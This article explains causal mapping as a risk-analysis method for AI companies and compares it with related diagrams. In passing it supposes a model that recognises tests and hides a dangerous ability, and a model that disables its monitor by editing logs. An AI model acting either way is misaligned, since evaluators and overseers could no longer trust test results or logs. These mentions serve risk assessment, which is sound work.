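# Causal mapping as a risk analysis method for AI companies

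## Causal maps, cognitive maps and influence diagrams

Causal mapping is a group method for studying what could go wrong. People write down events, draw an arrow wherever one event may lead to another, and examine the resulting network. Management researchers developed it for strategy workshops and large projects. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) recommends it to firms such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which aim to build AI that can match or outdo people across a wide range of mental tasks. Its worked example comes from *Systemic risk elicitation* (Ackermann, Howick and colleagues, 2014), a study of the risks in connecting renewable energy to a local electricity grid.

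The method addresses a weakness of the risk register, a list in which each risk has its own line and rating. A register works well enough when risks are independent, but often they aren't. For example, if a key engineer resigns, the schedule slips, so the team cuts testing short, which makes the product more likely to ship with a fault. A register would list these risks separately, and the resignation might get a low rating because its direct effect is small. Ackermann, Howick and colleagues (2012) argue in *Managing projects in an uncertain and volatile world* that the assumption of independence fails in practice, and that interactions between different types of risk often do a project the most damage.

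Risk assessment has three steps. Identification finds the risks, analysis studies their causes, consequences and likelihood, and evaluation determines whether the organisation can accept them. Causal mapping covers only part of analysis because, as Koessler and Schuett point out, a causal map does not give the likelihood of an event. Other diagrams do, including some that look almost the same as causal maps.

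### What a causal map contains

A group might draw four arrows between three events in an ordinary project: the team falls behind schedule, staff work long hours, and staff make mistakes.

- The team falls behind schedule → staff work long hours
- Staff work long hours → staff make mistakes
- Staff make mistakes → the team falls behind schedule
- Staff work long hours → (minus) the team falls behind schedule

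An arrow means "may lead to", a weak claim that leaves open how often the effect follows and how large it is. A minus sign reverses the claim, so a minus sign on an arrow from "long hours" to "falling behind" means that long hours may keep the team from falling behind.

The map contains two feedback loops, chains of arrows that return to where they started. In one, delay leads to long hours, long hours lead to mistakes, and mistakes lead to more delay. This is a reinforcing loop, which amplifies any initial change. In the other, delay leads to long hours and long hours reduce the delay, which makes it a balancing loop. A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs (or none) and balancing if it has an odd number. The map cannot show which loop will dominate, because that depends on how strong each effect is and how soon it occurs. For example, long hours may well reduce the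 delay this week but increase it next month.

Loops also suggest where to intervene. In *Using Causal Mapping in the Analysis of Semi-structured Interviews*, Pyrko and Dörfler found a loop among health workers in Scotland who had a website for sharing what they learned. Members emailed each other instead of using the site. This disappointed the course leaders who ran it, and members then had to explain their low participation to a government representative. Their trust in the site fell, so they kept using email. The map also had a minus arrow into the emailing from a statement about showing potential members the site's value. Pyrko and Dörfler identified that statement as a place to break the loop.

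### Kelly, Eden and the cognitive map

A cognitive map uses the same arrows but shows what one person believes about a problem. Its theory comes from the psychologist George Kelly, who proposed in 1955 that people make sense of the world in order to predict it, and that they do this through contrasts he called personal constructs. If two managers call a supplier "reliable", but one contrasts the word with "late" and the other with "cheap", they expect different things from the supplier.

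Colin Eden, a management scientist, turned this theory into a way to diagram problems. The Open University's *Diagramming for development 2* credits Eden and colleagues with devising the cognitive map in 1983. Kelly already had a tool, the repertory grid, for bringing out a person's contrasts, but Eden wanted richer models and more involvement from the person whose thinking was being mapped.

Ackermann, Eden and Cropper give rules for drawing cognitive maps in *Getting Started with Cognitive Mapping*. The mapper breaks an account into phrases of about ten words, keeps the speaker's own language, and asks "rather than what?" about each phrase. Goals go at the top of the page and means at the bottom. In their example of a manager choosing office locations, one statement reads "centralise our service at Leeds … open local offices", where the dots stand for "rather than". The arrow from this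 statement to "local representation" carries a minus sign because centralising works against it.

The three also warn that "there is no definitive map of an account". Two mappers with the same transcript will draw different maps, and skill matters a good deal. In the Scottish study, the mapper at first captured about 35 statements per hour of interview, but captured 70 to 100 after starting again twice and going back to the literature. An arrow on a cognitive map is therefore evidence of what somebody believes, as the mapper understood it, but it doesn't establish that the cause really has that effect.

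### From one person's map to a group's

A group can build a causal map together in a meeting, or a researcher can interview people separately and then merge their cognitive maps. In *Cognitive mapping expert views for policy analysis in the public sector*, Eden and Ackermann (2004) report using cognitive mapping to collate and compare many experts' views on a major policy issue for the UK Home Office's Prison Department.

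A careless researcher can do the most harm when merging maps. Suppose a nurse says that staff shortages lead to poor communication, and a manager says that poor communication leads to wasted spending. Treating "poor communication" as the same factor in both statements creates a path from staff shortages to wasted spending, which neither person mentioned. Finding such paths is a good reason to merge maps, provided both people meant the same thing. But if the nurse meant handovers between shifts and the manager meant memos from head office, the path exists only because they used the same words.

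To guard against this, Pyrko and Dörfler merge two statements only when their wording is similar and the surrounding statements and arrows are also related, so a merged map may contain the same words twice with different meanings. They also give their own additions a different colour so that readers can tell them apart from what the interviewees said. Their final map, based on 29 interviews, had 1,869 statements, far too many to check by eye.

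In *Stirling Revisited*, Howick, Ackermann and Andersen faced the same problem with maps from two workshops on a British market in renewable energy certificates. They merged events that were identical in meaning. Where they were unsure, they kept both events, drew an arrow between them, and asked the participants to check it at the next session. They then went through every feedback loop and consulted experts about doubtful arrows, since a single wrong arrow can create a false loop. They were particularly interested in loops that combined events from both workshops, because neither group could have seen such a loop on its own.

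### Fuzzy cognitive maps: numbers without probabilities

A fuzzy cognitive map adds numbers to the arrows. Each event has a level, usually between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully present), and each arrow has a weight between −1 and 1. The levels then change in rounds, according to one rule:

next level of an event = f(its present level + the sum, over its causes, of weight × present level of the cause)

Here f is a squashing function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A common choice is f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

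To apply the rule to the overtime example, suppose the arrow from delay to long hours has a weight of 0.8, long hours to mistakes 0.6, mistakes to delay 0.7, and long hours to delay −0.4. The team starts fully behind schedule but has no other problems.

| Round | Behind schedule | Long hours | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
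| Settled | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

In round 2, for instance, the sum for delay is 0.73 + 0.7 × 0.50 − 0.4 × 0.69, or about 0.80, and f turns 0.80 into 0.69.

Nothing in the rule ties a level to how often the event happens in real projects, so the 0.72 in the bottom row should not be read as a 72% chance of delay. Mistakes jump to 0.50 in round 1, although nobody had yet worked long hours, because this f turns 0 into 0.5. If all three events start at 0, meaning a project with no trouble at all, the levels still settle at 0.72, 0.80 and 0.78. If the squashing curve is made twice as steep, they settle at 0.92, 0.97 and 0.96 with the same arrows and weights.

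The numbers are better for comparisons. Holding long hours at 0, as if the firm had banned overtime, makes mistakes settle at 0.66 instead of 0.78 and raises delay from 0.72 to 0.77. So a group that believes these weights should expect a ban to reduce mistakes and make the delay slightly worse. Koessler and Schuett mention fuzzy causal mapping as a variant that allows quantification, but note that people do not usually use causal mapping this way.

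### Bayesian networks and influence diagrams

Unlike a causal map, a Bayesian network contains probabilities, so it can be used to calculate how likely an event is. It is a loop-free diagram of uncertain events, in which each event has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. Suppose a supplier has a 0.3 chance of delivering late, and a product launch has a 0.8 chance of slipping if the supplier is late and 0.2 if it is on time. The overall chance that the launch slips is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. The network can also be used to infer a cause from its effect. If the launch has slipped, the chance that the supplier was late is 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, up from 0.3.

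Calculating probabilities from such a diagram requires many estimates. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. The ban on loops is also a limitation. It exists because the analyst calculates an event's probability from its causes, and in a loop the event would be among its own causes. The analyst can avoid a loop by drawing each event once per time period, so that long hours in March lead to mistakes in April, but the diagram soon grows large.

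An influence diagram shows decisions and values as well as uncertain events. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date its invention to the mid-1970s and describe it as a replacement for awkward decision trees, which need a separate branch for every possible course of events. The appendix *Influence Diagrams* lists three rules: no loops, one measure of value, and no forgetting, meaning that the decision maker still knows at later choices whatever they knew at earlier ones.

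The meaning of an arrow in an influence diagram depends on what it points to. In Marks's (2004) lecture notes, an arrow into an uncertain event comes from something relevant to it, an arrow into a decision comes from something the decision maker already knows, and an arrow into a value comes from something used to calculate it. Marks adds that a missing arrow is more informative than one that is present. Leaving an arrow out of an influence diagram amounts to a claim that one thing has no direct bearing on another, whereas an arrow may be missing from a causal map only because the workshop ran out of time.

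In an extended version of the supplier example, a late delivery costs the firm £2m. The firm can place a backup order for £0.3m, which would cut the chance of lateness from 0.3 to 0.1. The influence diagram has one decision (whether to place the backup order), one uncertain event (whether the supplies arrive late) and one value (total cost). Arrows run from the decision to the event, and from both to the cost.

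- Without the backup: 0.3 × £2m = £0.6m
- With the backup: £0.3m + 0.1 × £2m = £0.5m

The backup saves £0.1m on average, so it is worth buying, but this conclusion depends heavily on the estimates. If the chance of lateness were still above 0.15 with the backup order, the firm would do better without it.

A causal map of the same problem would show that a backup order may prevent lateness, and that both lateness and the backup order may raise costs. These links are correct, but they don't help the firm decide whether to place the order.

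### One name for two diagrams

The term "influence diagram" has a second meaning in system dynamics, the simulation of systems whose behaviour depends on feedback. Coyle, in *A Method for Initial Formulation of System Dynamics Models*, uses "influence diagram" and "causal loop diagram" as synonyms and requires such a diagram to have at least one loop. Coyle's test is to start at any point and check whether the arrows lead back to it, with exceptions for outside inputs and for outputs that only measure performance. Every diagram that follows the decision analysts' rules would fail this test, because those rules forbid loops.

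Proust and Newell (2020) continue this usage in *Constructing Influence Diagrams & Causal Loop Diagrams*. They acknowledge that "influence diagram" covers several kinds of drawing, and use it for pictures of what people believe about cause and effect, including loops. When they add plus and minus signs, they call the result a causal loop diagram. Howick and colleagues call the diagram behind their simulation a "causal influence diagram". These diagrams closely resemble causal maps, but they connect quantities that rise and fall, such as travel time, whereas a causal map of risks connects events. A plus sign means that a rise in one quantity raises the other above what it would otherwise have been.

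Koessler and Schuett list influence diagrams among the techniques they left out. They mean the kind decision analysts use, since they define an influence diagram as a Bayesian network with actions in it. In the table, "influence diagram" has only that meaning.

| Diagram | Whose beliefs it shows | Loops allowed? | Gives probabilities? | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive map | One person's | Yes | No | How does this person see the problem? |
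| Causal map | A group's | Yes | No | Which events may lead to which? |
| Fuzzy cognitive map | Those of whoever sets the weights | Yes | No, only levels | Which way would a change push the other events? |
| Causal loop diagram | The modeller's and the client's | Yes; Coyle requires one | No | Which feedback could drive change over time? |
| Bayesian network | Experts' or analysts', often with data | No | Yes | How likely is this event, given what we know? |
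| Influence diagram | The decision maker's and advisers' | No | Yes | Which option has the best expected result? |

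## The Shetland workshops on renewable energy risks

Koessler and Schuett's example comes from Shetland, a group of islands off the north of Scotland. At the time, Shetland had no cable to the mainland grid. Most of its electricity came from a power station at Lerwick that needed replacing, partly because it was old and emissions rules had changed. The islanders wanted more renewable energy, but the local network could take only a limited amount.

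Scottish Hydro Electric Power Distribution (SHEPD), which runs the network, set up a trial called Northern Isles New Energy Solutions (NINES) to raise that limit. Shetland News' *Huge increase in use of local renewables* (2017) put the cost at £18m. The money paid for a one-megawatt battery at the power station, and for storage heaters and water tanks in 234 homes. The results would help the company design the new power station, and whatever it chose had to work for at least 20 years.

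SHEPD invited researchers to study the risks. Some of them had spent years working out why large projects overrun. According to the University of Strathclyde's *Project risk*, most of those projects had ended in a dispute between a contractor and an owner over who had caused the delays. The researchers traced the extra time and cost back, cause by cause, to the events that started the overruns. Ackermann, Eden and colleagues then used what they had learned to assess risks at a multinational firm with a history of massive overruns, as *Systemic risk assessment* describes. The task in Shetland was harder in one respect, because the researchers had no finished project to study and had to ask people what might go wrong.

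### How the workshops ran

Ackermann and colleagues describe three workshops in their 2012 paper. The first, a pilot, brought together the university researchers and company managers who ran NINES. The second was for islanders, including councillors and wind farm owners, and the third was for the company's technical staff. Each had 8 to 16 participants and lasted four to five hours.

The participants used Group Explorer, a type of software called a group support system, which lets everyone enter statements, arrows and ratings anonymously and at the same time. They worked in pairs, each pair sharing a laptop, and typed in any risk they could think of, whether technical, political, environmental or strategic. Each entry appeared on a shared screen, so one pair's idea could prompt another's. The facilitator sorted the entries into themes as they came in, which kept the list readable and made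 gaps easier to spot.

Participants were anonymous to each other, which reduces the pressure to agree with colleagues, but they were not anonymous to the researchers. A separate computer showed the facilitator which participants were contributing and what they wrote. *Learning from Mixed OR Method Practice* (Howick, Ackermann and colleagues, 2017) reports that the software also logged who entered each item.

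When the pairs ran out of risks to enter, they began drawing "may lead to" arrows between the risks. Explaining an arrow to the rest of the group often brought up a risk that nobody had entered.

The facilitator then picked out the risks with many arrows both in and out, and the pairs rated the impact of each from 0, for the risk that would affect the project least, to 100, for the one that could affect it most. The pairs also judged which risks were most likely in the next six months and which by 2013, when the company had to confirm its choice of energy sources to the regulator. The software then showed everyone's ratings on the shared screen, and the pairs discussed the results.

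The ratings only show how damaging each risk is relative to the others on the list. A risk rated 0 could therefore still do serious damage, and a 60 from the islanders may stand for a quite different loss than a 60 from the engineers. A severe risk with few arrows, such as a rare accident that needs no other event to set it off, might never be rated.

After the workshops, the researchers sent participants workbooks showing parts of the map so they could add risks or correct arrows. The researchers also interviewed participants from the second and third workshops to collect more material and ask what they thought of the process.

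### Finding the central risks

The researchers analysed the three maps separately. SHEPD preferred this because knowing who had attended each workshop helped it interpret the maps. The researchers gave more weight to themes that came up in all three workshops.

They looked for statements that were central in either of two senses. A statement is locally central if it has many arrows going in and out. It is globally central if it has many other statements within reach, including those several arrows away. The 2012 paper gives no formula for the global measure, but a common one is:

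global score = n₁ + n₂/2 + n₃/3 + …

Here n₁ is the number of statements one arrow away, n₂ is the number two arrows away, and so on. Arrows can be followed in either direction, and statements farther away count for less.

A small invented map shows how the two measures can differ:

- Pay is low, housing is scarce, contracts are short → few engineers apply for jobs
- Few engineers apply for jobs → the company lacks skilled staff
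- The company lacks skilled staff → faults take longer to repair
- Faults take longer to repair → homes lose power, wind farms shut down, repair costs rise

"Few engineers apply for jobs" has four arrows, three in and one out, while "the company lacks skilled staff" has only two, so the staff shortage looks half as important by the local measure. But its global score is 2 + 6/2 = 5, close to the 4 + 1/2 + 3/3 = 5.5 of "few engineers apply for jobs". The global measure is the better guide here, because every path from a cause to a consequence runs through the staff shortage. If the company could borrow engineers from the mainland, it would block all of those paths.

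Neither measure accounts for how likely or harmful an event is. A statement can score highly because the group happened to spend half an hour discussing it.

Finally, the researchers checked each map for feedback loops. The 2012 paper does not report how many they found.

### The size of the three maps

The same paper gives the number of statements and arrows in each map.

| Workshop | Statements | Arrows | Arrows per statement |
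|---|---|---|---|
| NINES team (pilot) | 145 | 150 | 1.03 |
| Islanders | 207 | 290 | 1.40 |
| Technical staff | 156 | 197 | 1.26 |

Ackermann and colleagues treat the ratio in the last column as a sign of how interconnected the participants thought the risks were. The pilot map had 145 statements and 150 arrows. Connecting 145 statements takes at least 144 arrows, so if the map was in one piece, it had only six extra arrows to form loops or second routes between events. On the same assumption, the islanders' map had 84 extra arrows and the technical staff's map had 42.

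The islanders' workshop produced the most statements and arrows, partly because it had the most participants. The pilot group spent more of its time on themes and less on arrows, so the researchers changed the schedule afterwards. The counts therefore don't show that the islanders saw more interconnected risks than the NINES team did.

Readers also cannot tell from the ratio whether a map contains loops. Three events in a ring have three arrows and form a loop with a ratio of 1, while four events with an arrow from each one to every later one have six arrows and a higher ratio, 1.5, but no loop. The ratio also counts far-fetched and obvious arrows equally.

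### What participants and the company made of it

The participants liked the workshops. Several told the researchers that the process had identified risks they would otherwise have missed, or had shown them how other people's risks connected to their own. One contrasted the process with the company's usual risk assessment, which similar people prepare each time, so that "you go where you know".

The company's two project managers agreed less about the workshops' value. Howick and colleagues report that the first began as a sceptic and changed his mind after one workshop. He valued the wider range of views and expected the workshops to influence how the company thought about risk. The second, who took over halfway through, struggled to name anything the workshops had changed in day-to-day risk assessment, though he thought people might have changed their behaviour without noticing. Still,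 the company said the results had affected which risks it assessed, including those it reported to the regulator, and it used risk workshops again on later projects.

Ackermann and colleagues report that people who had not attended the workshops found the maps overwhelming and asked for lists, so the researchers presented the results as a mixture of the two. This is awkward for a method meant to improve on the risk register, which is itself a list. A manager who reads only the list misses many of the causal links that the workshops were held to identify.

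Time was also short. One participant wanted longer to think of risks, but that would have left less time for drawing arrows. The workbooks were meant to help, but they produced very little material because people were busy with their ordinary jobs again. A company should probably expect to get most of its material during the workshops.

The researchers could not include a key supplier or the energy regulator, Ofgem, in the workshops, although SHEPD needed Ofgem's approval. The maps could therefore show only what the participants thought Ofgem might do. In late 2013 SHEPD proposed a plan for replacing the power station, but Ofgem (2017) says it was not satisfied that the plan offered value for money. In April 2014 it ordered the company to hold an open competition instead. Including Ofgem in the workshops might have given SHEPD an earlier warning, though nobody can know whether it would have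 led to a better plan.

### The second round and the decision tree

The researchers planned to repeat the workshops with all three groups in 2012, a year after the first round, to see how the risks had changed. According to Howick and colleagues, the company's technical team met again after 13 months, but the NINES team and the islanders did not, so there were four workshops in total. The 2017 evaluation does not report which of the technical team's priorities had changed.

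By then the company also needed probabilities, which the maps could not provide, to choose the size, design and location of a new power station. Two of the researchers built a decision tree. They took many of the uncertainties from the workshops, turned them into measurable quantities in interviews with managers, and asked a small number of company experts to assign probabilities to them. The fourth workshop helped by exploring the main uncertainties and what further data the tree needed. The second project manager called the tree critical to the project, because it fed into the cost-benefit analysis that the regulator required.

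The two methods did not fit together as well as the researchers had hoped. *Building a framework for integrated risk management of complex projects* (Houghton, Ackermann and colleagues, 2013) describes them as "parallel but interwoven", but the later evaluation is less positive. The researchers had first planned a reliability model and dropped it when the company's needs changed. They ended up working as two separate pairs, although one of the tree's builders sat in on three workshops. The first project manager said the gap between the two stages disappointed him most. The company was willing to use either method again but gave no sign of wanting to combine them.

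### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence that the workshops helped is mostly what participants and managers said about them. The researchers who ran the workshops also conducted the 17 interviews with participants, and people tend to be polite to the organisers of an event they attended. There was also no comparison group. Howick and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest looking at whether a client wants to use the method again. SHEPD did, which is some evidence that the workshops helped, since a busy company has little reason to repeat a five-hour meeting it found useless. But it doesn't show that the method finds more real risks than a cheaper one would.

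The success of NINES doesn't show whether the maps helped. Shetland News reported that renewables' share of the electricity on the local network rose from below 10% to about a third, but the battery, the heaters and the system that controlled them could have achieved this without the maps.

A better test would compare the maps with what happened next. The three maps contained 508 statements (some of them probably duplicates). The researchers could have checked which events occurred, whether they followed from the causes on the map, and what went wrong that nobody had mentioned. The 2017 evaluation makes no such comparison. Causal models of past projects sometimes face much tougher scrutiny, because in a legal dispute the other side has a reason to look for faults. Nobody had a similar reason with the Shetland maps. *Enhancing decision-making through new modelling methods of dependent risks*,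 from the University of Strathclyde, describes a multi-billion-euro arbitration over a construction project, in which Howick and Eden appeared as expert witnesses. They persuaded the tribunal that the other side's simulation models, which supported 70% of that side's case, were unreliable.

### Seven European cities

Members of the same group later used causal mapping to study the risks that cities face. *Knowledge Acquisition Using Group Support Systems* (Pyrko, Eden and Howick, 2019) reports on three one-day workshops with experts from seven European cities. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, lists the cities as Glasgow, San Sebastián, Kristiansand, Riga, Rome, Vejle and Bristol.

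This time the researchers turned the maps into a tool for people who hadn't attended the workshops. *The risk systemicity questionnaire* describes this tool, which is built around scenarios in which one risk sets off others. City planners can use it without reading a map of several hundred statements. The University of Strathclyde says that planners in Glasgow, Kristiansand, San Sebastián and Rome used it in 2017, and that Rome later developed measures including early warning systems for extreme weather. The university made these claims in a submission to a national research assessment, so it had good reason to present the work favourably. The claims are evidence that cities found the questionnaire usable, but they don't show whether its scenarios were accurate.

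## What Koessler and Schuett propose, and the AI maps that exist

Koessler and Schuett asked which techniques from other industries could help AI companies assess catastrophic risks, meaning roughly those that could kill several million people or severely disrupt the social and political order.

### How the review chose its techniques

Koessler and Schuett started from IEC 31010:2019, an international standard that lists widely used risk assessment techniques, and added others from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They then cut the list from more than 100 techniques to ten.

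Koessler and Schuett dropped techniques that cover only a company's own losses, techniques that neglect rare but very severe events, and most techniques for hardware failures. They also dropped techniques for making people reliable at routine tasks, because they saw no routine task at an AI company that could cause a catastrophe if done badly.

Koessler and Schuett favoured those remaining techniques that can handle interactions, because they expect technical, economic, political and social factors to combine in an AI catastrophe. A fault tree, which engineers use to trace a failure back to its causes, treats each event as either happening or not, and has no loops. It is therefore better suited to analysing a jammed valve than a race between companies, where each firm's haste gives the others a reason to hurry. They also preferred techniques that are forward-looking and combine many people's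 views. They mostly chose qualitative techniques, since the likelihood of an unprecedented event is hard to estimate.

Causal mapping is "recommended", the middle of the review's three grades of approval, between "encouraged" and "strongly recommended". Companies are advised to try it, preferably with specialised software, and to update their maps as they learn more.

The review leaves out influence diagrams and lists them in its appendix. Koessler and Schuett consider them similar to causal mapping and parts of cross-impact analysis, which they say can handle more complex interactions. They are right about loops, but the similarity is weaker than they suggest, because only an influence diagram can identify the best option, as in the example of the backup order. Cross-impact analysis can show how a decision changes the chances of other events, but not whether the change is worth the cost.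 The review does not discuss cognitive maps under that name.

### Four steps and two uses

Koessler and Schuett describe causal mapping in four steps. A group brainstorms events related to a problem, sorts them into clusters, draws arrows between them, and searches the map for central events, feedback loops and other patterns. This resembles the Shetland process, but without the ratings or the workbooks afterwards. The group can use sticky notes on a whiteboard, although software makes it easier to take part remotely and to revise the map later.

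The first use Koessler and Schuett propose is to map how a model's dangerous capabilities and tendencies affect one another. For example, a model that can recognise a test may hide a dangerous ability from the people testing it. If the map had an arrow from "the model can recognise a test" to "the model hides a dangerous ability", testers would know to check for the first before trusting a reassuring result on the second. If many arrows led out of one capability, the company might test for that capability first.

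The second use is to map the effects of an external audit framework. Koessler and Schuett suggest that a map could help companies decide whether to announce audits before or after they take place, and whether auditors should publish what they find. They don't draw the map, but a small invented one shows what it might add:

- Auditors publish serious criticisms → the company fixes the problems
- The company fixes the problems → (minus) auditors publish serious criticisms
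- Auditors publish serious criticisms → the company shares less with its auditors
- The company shares less with its auditors → (minus) auditors publish serious criticisms

The map has two balancing loops, and both reduce the number of published criticisms. An outsider who saw fewer criticisms could not tell whether the company had fixed its problems or started hiding them. This is a reason to guarantee auditors access to company records, which would weaken the loop in which the company hides its problems.

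These choices are now urgent. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before those standards exist. A mapping session held before the standards are settled could at least reveal side effects like the one above while the arrangements are still easy to change.

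### How the other techniques differ

Causal mapping is one of five analysis techniques in the review. The table compares it with the other four and with the fishbone method, which Koessler and Schuett classify as a way of identifying risks.

| Technique | How it differs from causal mapping | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Fishbone method | It works backwards from one unwanted event to its causes, sorted by category, and leaves out loops. | Recommended |
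| Bow tie analysis | It puts one event between its causes and its consequences and adds the safeguards on each side, but ignores how these affect each other. | Recommended |
| Cross-impact analysis | It asks experts how likely each event is on its own, and how likely it is if each of the others happens. | Encouraged |
| Delphi technique | It asks experts for anonymous forecasts, which they revise after seeing each other's reasons, and produces likelihoods instead of a map. | Strongly recommended |
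| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | It maps who or what controls a system, and asks how each control could fail to prevent harm. | Encouraged |

Cross-impact analysis covers interactions and also gives likelihoods, but Koessler and Schuett warn that it can take several months and that the simulations it usually relies on may neglect extreme outcomes, which matter most here. They recommend using several techniques together. For instance, a company could take causes and consequences from a causal map and use a bow tie diagram to check which of them have no safeguard.

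### Is it simple and quick?

Koessler and Schuett call causal mapping relatively simple and not very time-consuming. That is fair if the comparison is with cross-impact analysis. Each Shetland workshop took a total of 32 to 80 hours of its participants' time, which a large AI company can easily spare.

The people running the exercise do most of the work. In Shetland, experienced researchers led the sessions, analysed the maps and rewrote the results for people who had not attended. Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that leading a group can be "somewhat challenging", which probably understates the difficulty. An AI company trying the method for the first time can expect participants to find it easy, but will need an experienced facilitator and several days for the analysis.

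### Could rival companies map together?

Koessler and Schuett hope that anonymous, remote software could help leading experts from different companies work together, and might even ease worries about business secrets. Anonymity would help in some ways, for example by letting an engineer enter "companies shorten safety tests when a rival is about to release a model" without seeming to accuse an employer.

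But anonymity hides only who wrote a statement. If somebody enters "a model can disable its monitor by editing the log", every rival learns of the weakness, and in a small group they may well guess whose model it is. The facilitator may know for certain, since the Shetland software logged who entered each item. Koessler and Schuett raise a similar problem with the Delphi technique, where outside experts often need confidential information that a company may refuse to share even under a non-disclosure agreement.

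Joint mapping therefore seems more realistic for subjects that companies can discuss without revealing technical details, such as audits, regulation and competitive pressure. One company's map would also be least complete on these subjects, because the company would have to guess how its rivals will react. For dangerous capabilities, each company could draw its own map and give a trusted outside body a version with the secrets removed. That body would then have to merge the maps without assuming that two companies mean the same thing by "deception" or "loss of control".

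### Warning signs of transformative AI

The AI map that Koessler and Schuett discuss most fully comes from *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021), a paper on finding early signs, or "canaries", that AI is about to transform society. Its method is to ask experts which milestones AI has yet to reach, map which milestones make others easier, and watch the ones that many others depend on.

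An earlier version, *Canaries in Technology Mines* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2020), gives more detail about the experts. Of the 25, nine worked in machine learning, five in computer science with a focus on AI, three in philosophy, and the rest in fields such as psychology, neuroscience and mathematics. The interviewers asked them what was stopping deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, from matching an average adult at the mental skills that economically useful tasks require. They turned the answers into 34 milestones, ranging from grammar to conscious perception.

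Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves, without the experts, so it shows two researchers' view of how other people's milestones fit together. They say clearly that it is only an illustration. They had proposed a workshop in which mixed groups of experts would draw the arrows together, but did not hold one for this map. Koessler and Schuett cite it as an example of causal mapping without mentioning this. The 2020 version calls it a fuzzy cognitive map, but its arrows have no weights, so it can't be used to compute levels.

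The 2020 map had two central milestones, which Cremer and Whittlestone chose by counting outgoing arrows:

- Symbol-like representations, meaning that a system can break what it perceives into separate, reusable concepts.
- Flexible memory, meaning that it can store knowledge and use it again in new situations.

Flexible memory had five outgoing arrows. One led to continual learning, because a system that keeps learning has to store what it knows and revise it when new information arrives. The 2021 version, which appears to use the same interviews, added a third central milestone, the ability to reason about things that cannot be seen, such as another person's intentions. If the interviews were the same, the addition came from the two researchers' judgement rather than new evidence.

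AI has since passed several of the 34 milestones. Chatbots write grammatical sentences, follow long stories and answer questions about pictures. AI can now also reason mathematically and develop proofs, which the experts listed as another milestone.

It is much harder to tell whether the canaries gave any warning. On the map, symbol-like representations make both grammar and mathematical reasoning easier, so observers should have noticed progress in these representations first. But this milestone concerns how a system stores information internally, which is difficult to observe, and Cremer and Whittlestone left the design of tests to later work. Flexible memory is also hard to judge. An AI agent can save notes in a file and consult them during a later task, which fits part of the definition, but a critic could object that the underlying model has learned nothing.

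The progress since 2021 therefore neither confirms nor refutes the map. A company mapping dangerous capabilities could avoid this problem by using testable statements, such as "the model behaves differently when there are signs that it is being watched".

Cremer and Whittlestone also point out that a map of the capabilities AI still lacks may help researchers build them. This is another reason for companies to be careful about sharing capability maps, even ones that contain no trade secrets.

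### Feedback loops in regulation

Losi's *System dynamics and AI regulation* (2023) concerns governments more than AI models. Koessler and Schuett reproduce its diagram, in which ineffective regulation may reduce support for new regulation. If less support then leads to weaker rules, this forms a reinforcing loop, and one badly designed law could make the next one harder to pass. The diagram does not establish that this loop occurs in practice. Failed rules sometimes have the opposite effect, since a scandal can increase demand for stricter ones.

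WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues go further on a similar subject in *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (2026) by building a simulation. It connects AI development, harm to the public and regulation, and can plot how each might change over time. Users set some of the values themselves, so they can easily see how much a forecast depends on a particular assumption, though the smooth curves can make guesses look like measured results.

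### A welfare algorithm in the Netherlands

A more recent exercise did involve the people who work with a system. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied Avola, a program that helps staff in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that people wrote from the law, so it is far simpler than the models AI companies build. The city describes Avola in its algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms it uses, and the researchers wanted to know what this description leaves out.

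The researchers held two three-hour workshops, one for two city employees and one for four outsiders. Two of the outsiders worked for the municipal ombudsman, who handles complaints against the city, and two for civil society organisations. Two other participants took part only in interviews. Each workshop participant received a draft map on a large sheet of paper and a worksheet with 11 questions, worked alone for 40 minutes, and then compared notes with the group for another 40. The researchers merged the six marked-up maps into one.

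The arrows on this map show who controls whom and who reports to whom, as STPA requires, so this is not a causal map, where arrows mean "may lead to". The participants supplied material for the control map, and the researchers did the rest of the STPA themselves.

City staff added the politicians who approve the system, while the civil society staff added complaint channels missing from the register and asked who had carried out the risk assessments. The researchers then worked out how harm might occur. In one scenario, Avola uses outdated information about a citizen and wrongly recommends refusing benefits, and a caseworker who trusts the program too much approves the refusal. The citizen complains, but the city handles each complaint separately and never notices that the same error keeps happening.

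De Troya and colleagues conclude that they could not have found these hazards from the register alone. This is convincing, but the register is a weak comparison. They had also interviewed staff and read an internal assessment, which described Avola's errors as too marginal to quantify. The study does not show how many of the hazards they would have found from the interviews and documents without the workshops.

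The ombudsman's staff were the least enthusiastic and added the least to the map. They care more about what happens to a citizen than about how the system works, and one of them noted that the link between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. An AI company that invited outsiders to a workshop might get the same reaction. It would probably learn more from some of them by asking for cases in which a system had harmed someone, and drawing the arrows afterwards.

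### Maps from AI companies

None of these maps comes from an AI company's safety framework or risk report, and Koessler and Schuett cite no company's map. They assume that companies already do some kind of causal mapping on whiteboards, but offer no evidence for this.

A company could be using causal mapping without publishing the results. Koessler and Schuett warn that some bow tie diagrams need strong protection because attackers could exploit them, and a causal map that shows which single failure would set off the most others could be just as useful to an attacker. That risk is a weaker reason to keep the process secret. A company could disclose who took part, how many statements and arrows they produced, and which decisions changed as a result, without publishing the map itself.

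## A map of interacting AI risks, and where probabilities are needed

With no company's map to examine, an invented one has to serve. It follows a company that competes with a rival to release AI models, and it has eight events:

1. A rival releases a stronger model.
2. The company brings its own release forward.
3. The company cuts testing time.
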